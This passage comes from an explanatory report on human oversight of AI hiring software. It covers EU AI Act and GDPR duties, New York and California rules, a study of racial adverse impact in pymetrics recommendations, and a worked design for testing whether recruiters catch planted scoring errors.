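A vendor could try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph about automation bias, but in Graz neither the error warning nor the responsibility notice significantly improved people's choices. The right to override also has limits, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used it freely without choosing better applicants. These articles give people the opportunity to correct a system, but employers still have to check whether people correct it in practice.

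Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, reach a similar conclusion from the legal text. They suggest that oversight could make decisions fairer because people might correct the system's bias, can be held accountable when it causes harm, and can consider an applicant's circumstances. They argue that the Act only partially supports these aims, because it lacks provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and because explanations can themselves encourage over-reliance.

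### Later deadlines and a softer training duty

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that date the European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an alert from the law firm White & Case, explains that the delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still in development.

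The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as reported in Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. A tool that only converts résumés to a standard format might qualify, but software that evaluates and ranks applicants probably would not.

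The amending law also softened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must still take measures, but only to support the development of that literacy. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out that the law no longer requires any specific level.

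This change doesn't remove the separate training requirement in Article 26. Until December 2027, an employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a general AI course. After that, the people who oversee its hiring software will need to be competent to oversee that software.

### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Graz responsibility notice cites, already applies. It restricts purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which can include rejecting a job applicant. It allows exceptions, for example when automation is necessary for entering into a contract, but the employer must then still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

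An employer can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve every recommendation without considering it. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who can change a decision but sees only "Low match" may have too little information to judge whether it should be changed.

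In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's matching score. If an employer almost always rejects applicants who score below 60, calculating the score may count as the automated decision, even if a recruiter later clicks "reject".

For the payroll vacancy, the employer could truthfully say that a person chose everyone it invited, even if nobody had considered the 150 applicants outside the shortlist.

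The ICO, the British regulator, has found this problem under Britain's own version of the rules. Employers struggled to combine efficiency with meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate at each stage, most of all for rejections. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that employers must apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a stage. Its evidence comes from employers who volunteered to take part, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

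Rejections cause the most difficulty, probably because reviewing every applicant would remove much of the time saving. An employer that automates rejections needs a legal basis and the safeguards in Article 22. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* also requires British employers to assess the risks beforehand, even if the decisions are only partly automated.

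The EU may change its own rule, because the legislative package that changes the AI Act also includes amendments to the GDPR. White & Case reported in the summer of 2026 that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

### Audits in New York and human involvement in California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using a covered automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

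The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also doesn't cover whether recruiters understand the scores or correct them.

Human involvement can take a tool outside the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that considers the score only one factor among many can decide that the tool needs no audit.

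California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

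If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. A recruiter who agrees with a score without opening the résumé would fail the second condition. If the reviewer fails any condition, the business must generally notify applicants and give them information about how it uses the technology, and in some cases let them opt out. Covered businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

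| Rule | What it examines | What can still go wrong in the payroll vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether a competent person can understand and override the system | She has the training and the button but misses the errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person had a real influence on the decision | Her influence makes the decision worse |
| New York City | Whether the tool selects or scores groups differently | She adds a bias of her own, or copies errors that affect all groups equally |
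| California | Whether the reviewer understands, analyses and can change the result | She analyses the wrong score carefully and accepts it |

Employers in both New York and California have a reason to claim that people are firmly in charge. Surati and colleagues' interviews suggest that recruiters may sincerely support that claim, so a regulator would need better evidence than their word. Software logs could show how often recruiters opened résumés and how long they spent on them, though spending a long time on a résumé doesn't prove that a recruiter thought about it.

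### What an audit of the tool can miss

The way an auditor groups the data can also hide discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by the company pymetrics, which used their behaviour to decide whether to recommend them. It trained the model for each job by comparing at least 50 of the employer's current staff with random people from its own database.

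The researchers looked for adverse impact, which they defined as a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 that is also statistically significant. For significance, they divided the difference between two selection rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance. The result, z, had to be at least 1.96. In the payroll vacancy, 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women reached the shortlist, so:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.63

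The 0.25 is the selection rate for all applicants combined. The ratio of 0.67 is below the warning line, but 200 applicants are too few to rule out chance. With the same rates and 400 applicants, z would be 2.31 and the vacancy would count as having adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues found no racial group with a ratio below 0.80 when they combined all the positions, but at least one group had a ratio below 0.80 when they analysed each position separately.

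| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to white applicants, all positions combined | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Extra recommendations at the rate of the most-selected group | 29,320 | 11,513 |

The ratios in the first row follow from the published selection rates. The percentages of positions are corrected for the false alarms that testing hundreds of positions produces. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

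Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the difference. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for a warehouse job, and the reverse for a finance job. If each job has 100 applicants from each group, each group's combined rate is 50%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 1.00. For each job separately, the ratio is 0.67.

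The 26% and 15% are shares of applications, not of applicants as the summary states. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact. The study also can't establish the summary's claim that such tools increase racial bias, because it didn't compare the tools with how the same employers would have chosen without them.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's official guidance does not address this problem. Its example of an audit with data from several employers appears to combine all the data in one calculation. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately. If a position has few applicants, an auditor would need to combine data from similar positions or wait for more applicants.

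The study also found that the same people tended to go without a recommendation repeatedly. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of receiving no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Part of the reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Its scores were repeatable, unlike those on Manatal and Talenteria, so any mistake about a person could also carry over from one application to the next.

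An employer's audit can't detect whether its applicants are repeatedly rejected elsewhere, because the employer sees only the applications it receives. The research is also limited, since about 60% of the applicants studied had no recorded race, and the game-based tests it examined may differ from résumé screening. The researchers couldn't see how employers used the recommendations, so they measured the tool's contribution rather than final hiring decisions.

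That last gap is an example of what social scientists call the framing trap, in which people infer that a whole process is fair because one component passed a test. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) address it by mapping every step at which information changes or someone makes a decision. They used the method to assess a recruitment tool at a public-sector organisation, covering the vendor's system and the employer's process. Such a map can show where an error could pass from the software to the recruiter, but finding out how often the recruiter stops it requires a test.

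### A test of the whole process

The payroll employer could run such a test in a copy of its recruitment software, without affecting real applications. It would write 80 invented résumés in 40 matched pairs, each pairing a man and a woman with equivalent qualifications and experience. The two résumés in a pair would use different wording and name different employers to hide the purpose of the test. The candidates would be suitable for the job in half of the pairs and unsuitable in the other half.

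The employer would first submit each résumé to the real software several times to see what errors it makes without help. It would then set the scores for the test, making 60 correct and 20 wrong. Ten suitable applicants would score too low, eight of them women, and ten unsuitable applicants would score too high, eight of them men. A recruiter who copied the system would select 35% of the women and 65% of the men, a ratio of 0.54. A recruiter who judged everyone correctly would select half of the women and half of the men, a ratio of 1.00.

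Ten recruiters would each assess half of the résumés on screen A and the other half on screen B, with the order and the halves assigned at random. Each half would contain ten of the errors. Screen A would show the score first, while screen B would show each requirement next to the relevant lines of the résumé and reveal the score after the recruiter had rated them. If the real software puts low scorers behind a tab, both screens should do the same, so the test also measures whether recruiters look there.

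The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 20 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Correct decisions | 320 of 400 | 330 of 400 |
| Women selected | 84 of 200 | 91 of 200 |
| Men selected | 116 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Minutes per application | 1.5 | 2.5 |

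The second row is needed because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors. With screen B, recruiters caught 20 more errors but also overturned 10 more correct recommendations. The net gain was 10 correct decisions for 400 extra minutes, or 40 minutes each.

That gain depends on how many errors the employer planted. A quarter of the scores in the test were wrong. If only 5% were wrong in real use and recruiters behaved the same way, 400 applications would contain 20 errors. Recruiters using screen B would catch four more of them but overturn about 13 more correct recommendations, so their decisions would be less accurate overall. Screen B would improve accuracy only if the software was wrong more than about one time in seven. The employer therefore needs to estimate the software's real error rate before choosing a screen. It may still prefer screen B if missing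 a suitable applicant is much worse than interviewing an unsuitable one.

### What 20 planted errors can and cannot reveal

If a recruiter catches none of 20 errors, the employer can be fairly confident that she would catch fewer than about 14% of similar errors. That is enough to show a serious failure, and an employer that relies on her to catch errors would need to act without waiting for a larger study.

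With only two recruiters, the test is too small to compare two reasonably good screens, because each screen would produce only 20 judgements about errors. If the recruiters caught eight errors with screen A and 12 with screen B, the difference would be 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to 50. A test this small would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference exceeded 40 points.

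Ten recruiters produce 100 judgements per screen, which narrows the interval to about 6 to 34 points. This optimistically assumes the judgements are independent, even though the same people and errors appear repeatedly. More recruiters would also reveal little about other kinds of error. For example, if most of the planted errors involve certificates, the results may not apply to misread job titles.

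The selection-rate ratios are even less reliable. Screen A's 0.72 is below the usual warning line and screen B's 0.83 is above it, but chance could easily explain the difference, so an employer should not report that screen B passed and screen A failed. Comparing the ratios reliably would take many more decisions, and examining the results for women of a particular race would take even more.

Recruiters who know about the test will probably check more carefully than usual, so their results are best treated as an upper limit. The test also covers only the errors the employer thought to plant. To find others, someone has to read a random sample of the real applications the software rejected.
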